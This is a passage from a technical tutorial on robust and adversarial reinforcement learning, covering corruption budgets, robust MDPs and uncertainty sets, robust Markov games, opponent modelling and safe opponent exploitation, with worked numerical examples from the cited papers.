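The guarantee is weaker if the adversarial steps are scattered. The main term becomes H S^Λ √(TSA^(Λ+1)). With ten states, S^Λ is 1,000 for three adversarial steps and 10^20 for twenty. But this bound holds against a stronger benchmark, the best policy that can use everything that has happened in the episode. When the transitions are adversarial, such policies can do better than ones that use only the current state and step, because an earlier outcome may reveal what the adversary is doing in this episode.

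### When the learner doesn't know the limit

Each limit suits a different kind of tampering. The table shows how much of each limit an adversary would use over a million episodes with 20 steps it could alter, if every alteration completely redirects one step. For comparison, drift measures the same distance as C, but between consecutive episodes.

| Tampering | Total corruption, C | Total drift, V | Adversarial steps, Λ |
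|---|---|---|---|
| The same step in 100 isolated episodes | 200 | 400 | 1 |
| One permanent change halfway through | 1 million | 2 | 1 |
| The same step, switching every episode between two destinations | 1 million | about 2 million | 1 |
| A different step each episode, taking all 20 in turn | 2 million | about 4 million | 20 |

None of the three limits gives a useful guarantee in the last row, even though the adversary alters only one step per episode. A designer who expects someone to hack a particular router can justify a limit on Λ, but a number for C is much harder to justify because the adversary has no reason to reveal its resources.

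If an algorithm needs C as an input and the guess for C is too low, its regret bound no longer applies. If the guess is too high, the bound grows in proportion to the guess, even when nobody tampers with anything.

Jin and colleagues solve this by running several copies of their algorithm, each with a different guess of the budget, while a master algorithm learns which copy to use. If each guess is double the last, about 25 copies cover every possible budget in a game with 5 steps and a million episodes. Each copy learns only from the episodes in which the master uses it. A copy used in a tenth of the episodes is exposed to only about a tenth of the tampering, so it can work with a proportionally smaller budget. Regret is again of order √T + C, with extra logarithmic factors, and the algorithm doesn't need C as an input.

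This removes the need to guess C, but the regret still grows with the actual amount of tampering, so someone who doesn't know C also doesn't know how good the guarantee is. In easy environments, where the rewards come from a fixed distribution and the best action in each state is clearly better than the others, another version of the algorithm replaces √T with a term that grows only like log² T. That version needs C as an input, because using the master algorithm to handle an unknown C would itself add regret of order √T.

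Similar methods exist for the other limits. For drift, Schlisselberg and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wei and Luo on learning without prior knowledge of the changes. When the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, Schlisselberg and colleagues run a copy of their algorithm for every possible set of Λ adversarial steps and use EXP3 to choose among the copies. With three adversarial steps out of 20, there are 1,140 copies. This adds regret of order T^(2/3), which they suspect is more than necessary. The method also requires that the learner know Λ and that the adversarial steps stay the same in every episode.

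Even a learner that knew the budget wouldn't know when to expect an attack. An adversary with C = 200 can completely redirect one step in each of 100 episodes, and it will choose a step where the wrong transition forfeits all the reward that follows. In a 20-step game with a maximum reward of 1 per step, this can remove up to 2,000 in reward, or ten for every unit of budget. Jin and colleagues' bound holds whenever the attacks occur, but it limits only the total regret. Regret of 10,000 over a million episodes could mean losing 0.01 in every episode, or losing all 20 in 500 of them. Those 500 episodes could matter more to the operator of a power grid than all the others.

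If no limit on the rule changes is credible, the learner can still treat the rule-changer as an opponent whose moves are the possible transition rules. V-OL, the algorithm by Tian and colleagues from the previous section, then keeps its guarantee against the minimax value, but that value may be very low. In the combination lock, that value is zero if the opponent can send the learner to the bad state even after a correct action, so even a learner that never earns any reward would meet the guarantee. The guarantee is useful only if the designer can rule out such transitions.

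## When is it right to plan for the worst case?

A learner can always treat whoever changes the rules as a hostile opponent and choose the policy with the best worst-case reward, called a robust policy. But this gives up reward whenever the worst case doesn't happen. Whether a robust policy is worthwhile depends on what causes the changes. A storm is equally likely whatever the learner does, but an adversary can study the learner's policy before acting.

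### The argument from being targeted

The argument that a policy must allow for being targeted has three premises:

- The adversary can learn the policy.
- The adversary gains when the learner loses.
- The adversary can act on what it has learned at a cost below its gain.

If all three hold, the adversary will choose its attack to suit the learner's policy. The learner can't judge a new policy by the attacks it has already seen, because the adversary will attack the new policy differently. In the notation of the first section, a policy π is worth V(π, f(π)), where f(π) is the adversary's best response. If attacking is free and the adversary gains exactly what the learner loses, this value equals min_μ V(π, μ), and the best the learner can achieve is the minimax value.

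If the adversary can't learn the policy, its attacks can't depend on the policy, and the learner should weigh them by their probability, as it would bad weather. But secrecy is hard to maintain, because an attacker that moves second has time to watch the system and learn. Rios Insua and colleagues note that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge of a system, except perhaps for insiders, but attackers may not need it. The adversary that beat KataGo never saw the network's weights.

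Randomising is more dependable than secrecy because it hides the next action even when the policy is public. Yu and Sra describe an adversary that gives a reward of 1 to the action the learner is least likely to choose and 0 to all others. A deterministic learner with four actions always gets 0. A learner that chooses each action with probability 1/4 gets 1/4 on average, which is the best any policy can do.

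An opponent that doesn't gain from the learner's loss will pursue its own interests, so the learner should plan for that instead of the worst case. If an attack costs more than it brings in, a vulnerable policy is safe while that remains true. But the main cost may be finding the weakness, which an attacker has to do only once. If that costs 3,000 and each use brings in 3, the attack pays for itself after 1,000 uses. A policy that runs on thousands of machines can therefore attract attackers who would ignore a single copy.

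### Two routes

Suppose a learner chooses between two routes with these rewards:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Route A** | 9 | 6 |
| **Route B** | 7 | 7 |

If attacks come at random with probability q, route A is worth 9 − 3q on average, so B is better only when q exceeds 2/3. Compared with A, B loses 2 when there is no attack and gains 1 when there is one. In general, a robust choice is better on average when the probability of attack exceeds loss/(loss + gain), which here is 2/(2 + 1).

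Now suppose an adversary sees the route before deciding and gains 3 from attacking A. It attacks A whenever its penalty for attacking is less than 3, and it never attacks B. Route A is then worth 6, so the learner should take B. The probability of attack is 1 on A and 0 on B, so the learner can't treat it as a constant.

Suppose a learner estimates q, the probability of an attack, as the share of past days with an attack, and takes A whenever the estimate is below 2/3. Each day on A brings an attack and raises the estimate, while each day on B lowers it. The learner ends up taking A on about two-thirds of days and averages 6.33 per day, when it would have earned 7 per day by always taking B.

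The learner can do better than 7 if the adversary must prepare before the learner sets out and knows only the probability x that the learner will take route A. An attack then gains the adversary 3x on average. If the attack costs 1.5, it is worthwhile only when x is above one half. A learner that takes A slightly less than half the time therefore deters the adversary and averages nearly 8. Planning for the worst case ignores the adversary's costs, so it would keep the learner on B and miss this higher average.

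The learner may also be unsure whether such an adversary exists. Suppose that, with probability p, there is an adversary that sees the route and can attack at little loss to itself. Route A is then worth 9 − 3p, and the threshold is again 2/3. The learner should therefore take A if p is below 2/3, even when all three premises would hold for an adversary that was present. But p is hard to estimate, because the learner learns nothing about it on days it takes B, and a patient adversary could wait a while before attacking A.

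### Planning against every move

Minimax-Q, the algorithm that Littman tested on grid football, applies worst-case planning to the opponent's moves in a zero-sum Markov game. After a move from s to s' with actions a and b and reward r, it updates

Q(s,a,b) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,b) + α [r + γV(s')]

V(s) = max_π min_b Σ_a π(a) Q(s,a,b)

where π gives the probability of each of the learner's actions in s. To find π, the algorithm solves a linear program. It looks for the largest v such that the learner's expected reward is at least v against every move b.

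Suppose an attacker can shoot straight ahead or step aside, and a defender can block either option. The current table entries are:

| | Defender blocks ahead | Defender blocks the side |
|---|---|---|
| **Shoot ahead** | 0 | 1 |
| **Step aside** | 0.5 | 0 |

If the attacker shoots with probability p, its expected reward is 0.5(1 − p) against a defender that blocks ahead and p against one that blocks the side. The smaller of these rewards is largest when the two are equal, at p = 1/3, so the state is worth 1/3. The attacker should shoot only a third of the time, although shooting has the highest possible reward. If an earlier move led to this state with no immediate reward, and that move's old entry was 0.5, then with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 the new entry is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.48.

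Solving a linear program at every step takes a lot of computation, and Littman suggested that approximate solutions might be enough. In games where players take turns, such as Go, the linear program is unnecessary because some deterministic policy is optimal.

Littman's experiment also shows that planning for the worst case can mean winning fewer games against a weak opponent. Of the two policies trained against a random opponent, the Q-learning one won about 11,200 games against that opponent in 100,000 steps, and the minimax-Q one won about 6,500. The minimax-Q policy scored more slowly because it was optimised for a much better defender, but it was also much harder to exploit.

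### Planning against changed rules

Minimax-Q assumes fixed transition probabilities. A robust Markov decision process drops this assumption. For each state and action, the designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫(s,a), which contains all the next-state distributions the policy should be prepared for. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory. The value of a state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

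V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} [r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s') V(s')]

This is the ordinary equation with a minimum added. The learner picks an action, and an imagined adversary then picks the worst distribution in the set.

As an example of one such calculation, or backup, suppose a delivery robot can take a bridge or a road. The bridge leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a breakdown, worth 0, with probability 0.1. The road always leads to a state worth 8. There is no immediate reward or discounting. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.2, so the adversary can move up to 0.2 of the probability from some outcomes to others.

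| | Normal value | Worst case if only the usual outcomes can occur | Worst case if any outcome can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bridge** | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| **Road** | 8 | 8 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |

The robot normally prefers the bridge. If the adversary can only change the probabilities of outcomes that are already possible, the road is safer. If the adversary can also cause breakdowns on the road, the bridge is better again. So a designer must decide which outcomes the adversary can cause, as well as how much it can change the probabilities.

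Many uncertainty sets are built from data. Iyengar's set contains every distribution p for which the relative entropy D(p‖p̂) is at most t. Relative entropy measures how far p is from the observed frequencies p̂. The limit t depends on the desired confidence and is proportional to 1/n for n observations. If the robot has crossed the bridge successfully in 90 of 100 attempts, the 95% set contains success probabilities down to about 0.84. With 9,000 successes in 10,000 attempts, the lowest probability in the set is about 0.894. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* also builds a confidence region from past observations and finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

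These sets protect against estimation errors, so they shrink as data accumulate, even though an adversary's power does not. Ten thousand crossings show precisely how the bridge used to behave, but they don't limit what someone can do to it tomorrow. To protect against an adversary, the size of the set has to be based on what the adversary is known to be able to tamper with.

Planning for the worst case usually requires only modestly more computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui show in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that computation grows only by a logarithmic factor for several kinds of uncertainty set. In Iyengar's tests, the robust form of one standard algorithm took about twice as long as the ordinary form with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

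### Why independence helps and what it costs

The robust Bellman equation handles each state and action separately. This works only if the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for the others, a condition called rectangularity. The learner can then combine the worst cases for each part into the worst case for the whole problem, working backwards from the last step. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the problem seemed hard to solve when the adversary has to pick one set of transition probabilities and keep it. They instead solved the version where the adversary chooses independently at each step, which may overstate the danger but never understates it.

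Independence makes policies more cautious because it can allow combinations that could never occur. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and reveals first whether it is green, then its colour. A learner who bets on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the proportions of blue and green.

But a rectangular set treats the two announcements as if they came from different urns. In the worst case, the first urn has no blue balls, so the chance of "not green" is 1/3. The second has 60 blue balls and no green ones, so the chance of red given "not green" is also 1/3. The robust calculation multiplies these to get a 1/9 chance of winning.

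A rectangular set also overstates the threat from an adversary with a limited budget. Suppose a robot must pass 20 junctions, and an attacker can cut its chance of getting through from 1 to 0.9 at only one of them. The robot's true worst case is a 90% chance of arriving. A rectangular set allows the attack at all 20 junctions at once, which lowers the chance to 0.9^20, or about 12%.

Randomising also doesn't help when the uncertainty set treats each action independently. Suppose an adversary can block one of two corridors. If the set contains only those two possibilities, a robot can flip a coin and get through half the time. If the set treats each action separately, it also allows both corridors to be blocked, so in the worst case the robot never gets through. This is why Iyengar can prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal in his model, while minimax-Q often has to randomise.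 Sets that link the actions within a state but keep the states independent are called s-rectangular, and *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) treats full independence as a special case of them.

Rectangularity also lets the adversary change the transitions every time the learner returns to a state. Iyengar proves that this freedom doesn't hurt a stationary policy, because the adversary's best response is to choose the same transitions on every visit. But if the transitions are unknown and fixed, a learner that remembers what happened may do better than any stationary policy.

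Iyengar suggests that assuming independence over time suits road traffic, where delays can change before a driver returns to the same junction. It suits data networks less well, because messages return to a node long before conditions change. The assumption is also reasonable when an attacker can tamper with every part of a system at will, but it is too cautious when the changes have a single cause or the attacker has a small budget.

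### Several players, each with its own worst case

Game theorists usually handle unknown payoffs by assuming that players share a probability distribution over them. Aghassi and Bertsimas dropped this assumption for one-shot games and had each player respond to its worst-case payoffs, as described in *Robust optimal policies for team Markov games* (2021). Later work extended the idea to Markov games.

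In a robust Markov game, each player i has its own uncertainty set U_i and judges a joint policy π by

min_{P ∈ U_i} V_i(π, P)

A robust Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can raise its own worst-case value by changing only its own policy. Each player may be planning for a different worst case, so these worst cases may not all be able to happen at once.

A small change in a game's rules can greatly change its ordinary equilibria. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game between a fisherman and law enforcement, in which the fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. When one parameter of the environment is 0.051, the players reach an equilibrium with no punishments, but when it is 0.049, they reach one in which he loses the licence. A robust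 equilibrium stays the same in both cases. The game is invented, so it doesn't show how common such large changes are.

This kind of robustness applies only to the rules of the game. Each player still expects the others to follow the equilibrium, so in a general-sum game a player may have no protection against another who deviates from it to cause harm.

Robust equilibria can also be harder to compute. A linear program can solve an ordinary two-player zero-sum matrix game. But *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) cites a proof that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in zero-sum games if the rewards are uncertain. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PPAD-hard problems. The two players prepare for different worst cases, so their worst-case payoffs may no longer add up to zero.

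Many researchers therefore aim for a robust coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends actions to everyone and no player can improve its worst case by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations.

Learning one from samples is also difficult for another reason. In an ordinary game, a learner can average over the other players' moves and treat them as part of the environment, but Wang shows with a small example that this fails in a robust game. Suppose one state is worth 0 and another 1, and the adversary can move half the probability. The other players choose with equal probability between two moves, each leading to a different state.

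If the learner calculates the worst case for each move separately, it gets 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4. If it averages the moves first, each state starts with probability 1/2, and the adversary can move all the probability to the state worth 0, so the worst case is 0.

Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the transitions for every combination of moves. The number of samples they need is of order

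S H³ D ∏A_i / ε²

where S is the number of states, H the number of steps, A_i the number of actions of player i, and ε the allowed error. D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest radius of any player's uncertainty set. The product ∏A_i is the number of joint moves, which is nearly 10 million for ten players with five actions each.

Wang's algorithm avoids the product. In each round, the players choose their moves at random from their current policies, and a simulator returns a batch of n possible next states for that one combination. Each player calculates its own worst case from the batch and updates its probabilities by a rule like EXP3's. If next-state values range from 0 to 1, the average error from using a batch is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.05 for 100 samples, however many states there are. The total number of samples is of order

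S A* H⁵ D⁴ / ε⁴

where A* is the largest number of actions any single player has. For ten players with five actions each, 20 states, 10 steps, a radius of 0.2 and an allowed error of 0.5, this comes to about 10^11, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 4 × 10^12 for the earlier bound. With five players, the earlier bound is smaller. The numbers are far too large to use as a practical guide, but they show that the cost of robustness needn't grow exponentially with the number of players.

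The earlier paper *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids the exponential growth by using a different uncertainty set. In this set, called a contamination set, the normal transition happens with probability 1 − θ and anything can happen with probability θ. A move whose normal value is v is then worth (1 − θ)v plus θ times the value of the worst state, so averaging over the other players' moves causes no error.

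Other recent papers extend the theory to different kinds of games. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) covers games with too many states to list in a table. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2025) proves that equilibria exist in games that go on indefinitely and gives algorithms that find them.

Wang assumes a simulator that can start from any state and combination of moves, as do Shi and colleagues. Learning from live play is harder because the worst case may depend on states that rarely occur under normal rules. Wang cites a proof that even a single agent can't learn a robust policy efficiently from live play without further assumptions.

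### How much reward does caution give up?

The most common objection to robust policies is that they give up reward under ordinary conditions to prepare for something that may never happen. Iyengar measured this loss in randomly generated problems where the learner must decide when to stop and collect a reward. At a 95% confidence level, robust policies earned about 15% less than ordinary ones under the estimated transition probabilities, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar suggests that the two kinds of policy differ in only a few critical states, which would explain why the loss is so small.

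These percentages don't show whether the robust policy is worth using. Suppose the ordinary policy earns a reward of 100 normally and 20 in the worst case, while the robust one earns 85 and 50. The robust policy loses 15 normally and gains 30 in the worst case, so its expected reward is higher if the worst case has a probability above 1/3. If the worst-case rewards are 4 and 10 instead, the robust policy still earns 2.5 times as much in the worst case, but it gains only 6, and the threshold rises to 71%. Iyengar reports only three runs and calls the results preliminary.

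If an adversary chooses when the worst case happens, how often it happened in the past is a poor guide to these thresholds, as the two routes showed. A 15% loss may then be worth accepting to protect against the worst case. But when faults are random, the objection is often right, and a policy that maximises average reward is better unless a rare disaster would be unacceptable.

### What if the real attack is outside the set?

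A robust policy's guarantee covers only the changes in its uncertainty set, but a change slightly outside that set does limited damage. Suppose a game has 20 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the adversary can move 0.01 more probability at each step than the designer allowed for. At worst, the learner loses all the reward from later steps with that extra probability, so the total loss it adds is at most 0.01 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 1.9.

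An adversary that replaces the learner's actions can move all the probability from one outcome to another. That is a shift of 1, five times the radius of 0.2 in the delivery example. False rewards don't change the transitions at all, so even the largest set of transition probabilities doesn't cover this kind of attack.

Listing specific attacks is more useful than making the set as large as possible, which wouldn't solve the problem. If the adversary can move all the probability in the delivery example, the bridge and the road are both worth 0, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that a set can consist of K separate scenarios, with computing time growing only in proportion to K.

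Rios Insua and colleagues recommend starting from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They also describe defences that react to an attack, such as detecting it, retraining the system often or having experts check its decisions. These can help against attacks that nobody thought to plan for.

### Opponents with interests of their own

In a general-sum game, the worst case may require the opponent to hurt itself. Take the Up and Down game from the first section, where the learner chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

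| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A learner that prepares for a hostile opponent plays Up, which guarantees a payoff of only 1. If it instead commits to playing Down 60% of the time, an opponent that cares about its own payoff gets 0.6 from Right and 0.4 from Left, so it plays Right, and the learner averages 2.4. This is slightly less than the Stackelberg value of 2.5, but it leaves a margin for error. The opponent will still choose Right unless it is willing to give up more than 0.2 per round to harm the learner.

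If the opponent is hostile, it plays Left, and the learner gets 0.4 instead of the 1 it could have secured. The commitment yields 1.4 more than Up against a self-interested opponent and 0.6 less against a hostile one, so it is the better choice unless the opponent is more than 70% likely to be hostile.

Littman acknowledged that restricting his study to zero-sum games left out cooperation. He later proposed friend-or-foe Q-learning, in which, as Rios Insua and colleagues describe it, the agent knows in advance whether its opponent is an adversary or a collaborator. The agent then doesn't have to treat every opponent as an adversary, but the method depends on this information being correct, and an adversary has an incentive to pose as a collaborator.

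To use the opponent's interests, the learner must also know its payoffs. Rios Insua and colleagues criticise game-theoretic security models for assuming that both sides know the payoffs, since real attackers try to hide theirs. In the Up and Down game, the learner can choose the 60% commitment only if it knows that both columns of payoffs in the table are correct. It can play Up without knowing the opponent's payoffs, because Up gives it at least 1 whatever the opponent wants.

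## Can a learner exploit its opponent without becoming exploitable?

A learner that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, including one that always plays rock. To do better, it has to predict the opponent's moves and respond to them. It could beat the rock player every round by always playing paper, but it would then lose every round if the opponent switched to scissors. A learner that models its opponent therefore has to decide how far to rely on the model and how far to guard against the worst case.

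### Five approaches

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five groups, in order of increasing sophistication, by what they assume about the opponent.

| Approach | Assumption | Example | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The opponent never changes | Fictitious play, Q-learning | Any lasting change of strategy |
| Forget | Recent play is the best guide | WoLF-PHC, a variant of Q-learning that keeps adjusting its learning rate | Changes that outpace the forgetting |
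| Respond to known types | The opponent is one of a few types | Minimax-Q | A type that isn't on the list |
| Learn a model | The opponent keeps each strategy for a long time | RL-CD | Frequent switches, or switches timed to exploit the model |
| Reason about the opponent's reasoning | The opponent models the learner too, to a certain depth | Level-k reasoning | An opponent that reasons more deeply or from a different starting point |

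A learner that forgets old rounds to keep up with a changing opponent is just as predictable as one that remembers them. Suppose a learner remembers the last five rounds of rock, paper, scissors and plays whatever beats the opponent's most common move in them. After a run of rocks, it plays paper. The opponent plays scissors three times. Scissors are then three of the last five moves, so the learner switches to rock. The opponent then plays paper three times, then rock three times, and repeats the cycle, winning every round.

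Giving a learner a list of known opponent types works well while the list is complete. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that expects its opponent to switch among three strategies, including tit-for-tat and Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. If the opponent adds a fourth strategy, the learner will respond badly after most switches. Minimax-Q also relies on a list of types, but its list has only one, an opponent that minimises the learner's reward.

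For a learner to reason about its opponent's reasoning, the designer first has to specify how a player behaves if it doesn't reason about anyone. Each further level of reasoning adds computation.

### Averaging over a belief about the adversary

Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, combine a learned model with levels of reasoning. Their threatened Markov decision process adds two things to an ordinary MDP: the adversary's set of actions B, and the learner's belief p(b|s), which gives the probability of each adversary action b in state s. Like minimax-Q, the learner keeps a value for every pair of actions. It updates them by

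Q(s,a,b) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,b) + α [r + γ max_a' Σ_b' p(b'|s') Q(s',a',b')]

Minimax-Q assumes the worst about the adversary's next action, while this rule averages over the adversary's possible actions, weighted by the learner's belief. In the previous section's example, the attacker earned 1 for shooting ahead unless the defender blocked ahead, and 0.5 for stepping aside unless the defender blocked the side. If the attacker believes that the defender blocks ahead 80% of the time, it expects 0.2 from shooting and 0.4 from stepping aside, so it steps aside every time. If the belief is correct, it earns 0.4 on average instead of the minimax value of 1/3. But if the defender starts blocking the side every time, the attacker earns 0 for as long as it keeps stepping aside, while the minimax policy would still earn 1/3.

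The simplest way for the learner to predict the adversary's actions is to count its past ones, as in fictitious play. The learner can start with initial counts that reflect what it expects. This learner is at level 1 because it treats the adversary as level 0, an agent that doesn't reason about the learner. A level-2 learner assumes that the adversary is at level 1 and counts the learner's actions in the same way. It therefore keeps a second table, in which it estimates the value of each action to the adversary. It updates this table as the adversary would and predicts that the adversary will usually choose the action with the highest value. If it doesn't know the adversary's rewards, it can assume that they are the opposite of its own.

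Gallego and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called "friend or foe", from a 2017 set of safety benchmarks. The learner walks to one of two boxes, one holding a reward of 50 and the other a penalty of 50. An adaptive adversary estimates how often the learner chooses each box, giving more weight to recent choices, and puts the reward in the box with the lower estimate.

The first experiment removed the room, so the learner only had to choose a box, and ran for 5,000 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning lost on average because it chooses the box with the better record, and the adversary responds by moving the reward. A level-1 learner that remembered roughly the last five adversary moves averaged about 0, this game's minimax value. The level-2 learner earned a positive average reward. In the full room, where each step gave a reward of −1, Q-learning did even worse, and the level-2 learner again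 outperformed it.

This adversary is easy to exploit, however, because it follows a deterministic rule. A learner that reproduced its estimates exactly could collect 50 every time, just as an opponent can beat fictitious play in every round of matching pennies. An adversary that reasoned one level further would predict the level-2 learner's choice and put the penalty there. Gallego and colleagues did not go beyond level 2, so their experiment shows the benefit of being one level above the adversary but does not show what happens to a learner one level below it.

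Another experiment used the repeated game of chicken, in which each player does best to stand firm if the other gives way, but both lose heavily if neither does. An opponent using WoLF-PHC exploited a level-1 learner and did better than it, but did worse than the level-2 learner.

A learner usually won't know its opponent's level. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest assigning a probability to each of several opponent models, then raising the probability of whichever model accounts for the adversary's latest action. This helps the learner identify an opponent that stays at one level. But an adversary could act like a simple opponent until the learner is convinced, and then change.

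### How long does it take to notice a switch?

Learners that model their opponent usually assume that it rarely switches strategies and that each strategy is stationary. According to Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, such a learner should detect each switch and recognise when an old strategy returns, so that it doesn't have to relearn that strategy. Until the learner detects a switch, it keeps responding to the opponent's previous strategy.

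Suppose an opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. A learner that always plays paper earns 0.4 per round on average. If the opponent switches to 60% scissors and 20% each of rock and paper, the learner loses 0.4 per round on average. If the learner knows that these are the only two possible strategies, each scissors it sees triples the odds that the opponent has switched, and each rock divides them by three. After a switch, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.55 per round on average. Starting from even odds, they take about 7 rounds to reach 20 to 1 and about 16 to reach 1,000 to 1.

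The learner loses about 3 points if it waits for odds of 20 to 1 that a switch has happened, and about 6 if it waits for 1,000 to 1. The lower threshold saves reward after a real switch but causes more false alarms, each of which makes the learner give up a good response.

An opponent that knows the delay can exploit it. If the learner takes D rounds to notice a switch, the opponent can switch every D rounds, cycling from mostly rock to mostly scissors to mostly paper. The learner is then always responding to the previous strategy and loses 0.4 per round. It breaks even only if the opponent keeps each strategy for 2D rounds.

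Detection takes much longer when the learner doesn't know the opponent's possible strategies in advance. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured this in Leduc poker. Their learner puts similar decisions into groups, such as all decisions with the same private card when facing a raise, and compares the opponent's action frequencies in each group with those of an equilibrium strategy. It repeatedly checks 30 frequencies at once, so it needs wide margins of error to keep the chance of any false alarm in a match below 5%.

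If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time when the equilibrium frequency is 10%, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 observations to confirm the deviation. In its main configuration, it ignores the first 10 percentage points of any deviation, which leaves only 8 to detect. A match of 800 hands provides tens of observations per group. Against 12 opponents that deviated slightly at many decisions, the learner found something to exploit in 1 after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. These opponents never changed their strategies. An opponent that switched every few hundred hands could change strategy before the learner had detected how it was deviating.

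### Teaching a false model

An opponent can also choose its early moves to make the learner believe something false, and then exploit the learner's response. Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this danger in 2007. This deception is a simple kind of opponent shaping that doesn't require detailed knowledge of the learner's update rule.

A learner might play rock, paper, scissors at random for 20 rounds while counting its opponent's moves, and from then on play the best response to the frequencies it has seen.

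| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Learner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | rock | random | 0 on average |
| 21–30 | scissors | paper | −10 |

After the opponent has played 20 rocks and s scissors, always playing paper would have scored 20 − s points and always playing rock would have scored s, so the learner keeps choosing paper until it has seen 10 scissors. The opponent can use the same counts to predict the learner's next moves. Watching for longer before responding makes the problem worse. If the learner had seen 200 rocks, it would have kept playing paper through 100 rounds of scissors.

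Teaching doesn't lower the opponent's expected score here, because every move averages 0 against a random player. A learner that abandoned its model after three losses would limit its loss to 3 points. But if it then went back to watching, the opponent could mislead it again as often as it liked.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes this problem from that of a merely inaccurate model, and argues that a good method has to handle both. An inaccurate model can cause serious losses by itself. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling built models of several poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a response to each model. They then played these responses against all the programs in two-player limit Texas hold'em. The table shows some of the results in thousandths of a small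 bet per hand.

| | Against A60 | Against PsOpti4 | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to A60 | 2,170 | −442 | −142 |
| Response to PsOpti4 | −227 | 137 | −129 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 36 | 56 |

A60 is a very weak program that loses 2,170 per hand to the response designed for it, nearly three times what a player loses by always folding. Yet the responses designed for other programs all lost to A60. The approximate equilibrium strategy beat or tied every program in the comparison, but won far less than the response designed for each program would have.

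### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues looked for a policy that would exploit the opponent without losing so much when the learner's model of it is wrong. In their modified game, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play any strategy. The learner's equilibrium policy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. It ranges from an ordinary equilibrium policy at p = 0 to a best response to the model at p = 1.

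In rock, paper, scissors, if the model is "always rock", there are only three different responses.

| p | Learner's policy | Average reward if the model is right | Average reward in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | always paper | 1 | −1 |

When p is below 1/3, the opponent can use its free moves to offset the forced rocks and play all three moves equally often overall, which leaves the learner nothing to exploit. For middle values of p, the learner plays mostly paper, with some rock to protect against scissors.

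This protection makes the restricted response much better than a simple mixture. Playing paper in a third of rounds and choosing at random in the others would also limit the learner's loss to 1/3, but it would win only 1/3 against an opponent that always plays rock, half as much as the restricted response. Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same limit on its losses does better against the model than a restricted Nash response.

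*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) had already proposed choosing the best policy among those that lose at most ε in the worst case. Finding that policy directly took too much computation in all but very small games. A restricted Nash response only requires solving a slightly changed version of the original game, so any method that finds equilibria can compute it. Johanson and colleagues computed one for a simplified version of Texas hold'em in less than a day on one processor. They found that giving up a small amount of winnings against the model greatly reduced the possible losses.

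*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to general-sum games and games with several opponents. There, the learner assumes that each opponent follows the learner's model of it with some probability and otherwise plays in its own interest.

The parameter p limits the loss per round but not the total. An opponent that has taught the learner to expect rock can win 1/3 of a point against the middle policy in every later round, or about 333 points over 1,000 rounds, unless the learner changes p. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, adjusts the permitted loss during play, but its guarantee applies only in the long run.

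### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A learner can exploit its opponent safely if it risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, developed algorithms that do this in repeated two-player zero-sum games. An earlier paper had conjectured that exploiting an opponent always puts the minimax value at risk, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

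The learner keeps an account k, which starts at 0. In each round it chooses the policy π that does best against its model, among the policies whose worst case is at most k below the minimax value v*. After the opponent plays b, the learner updates the account:

k ← k + V(π, b) − v*

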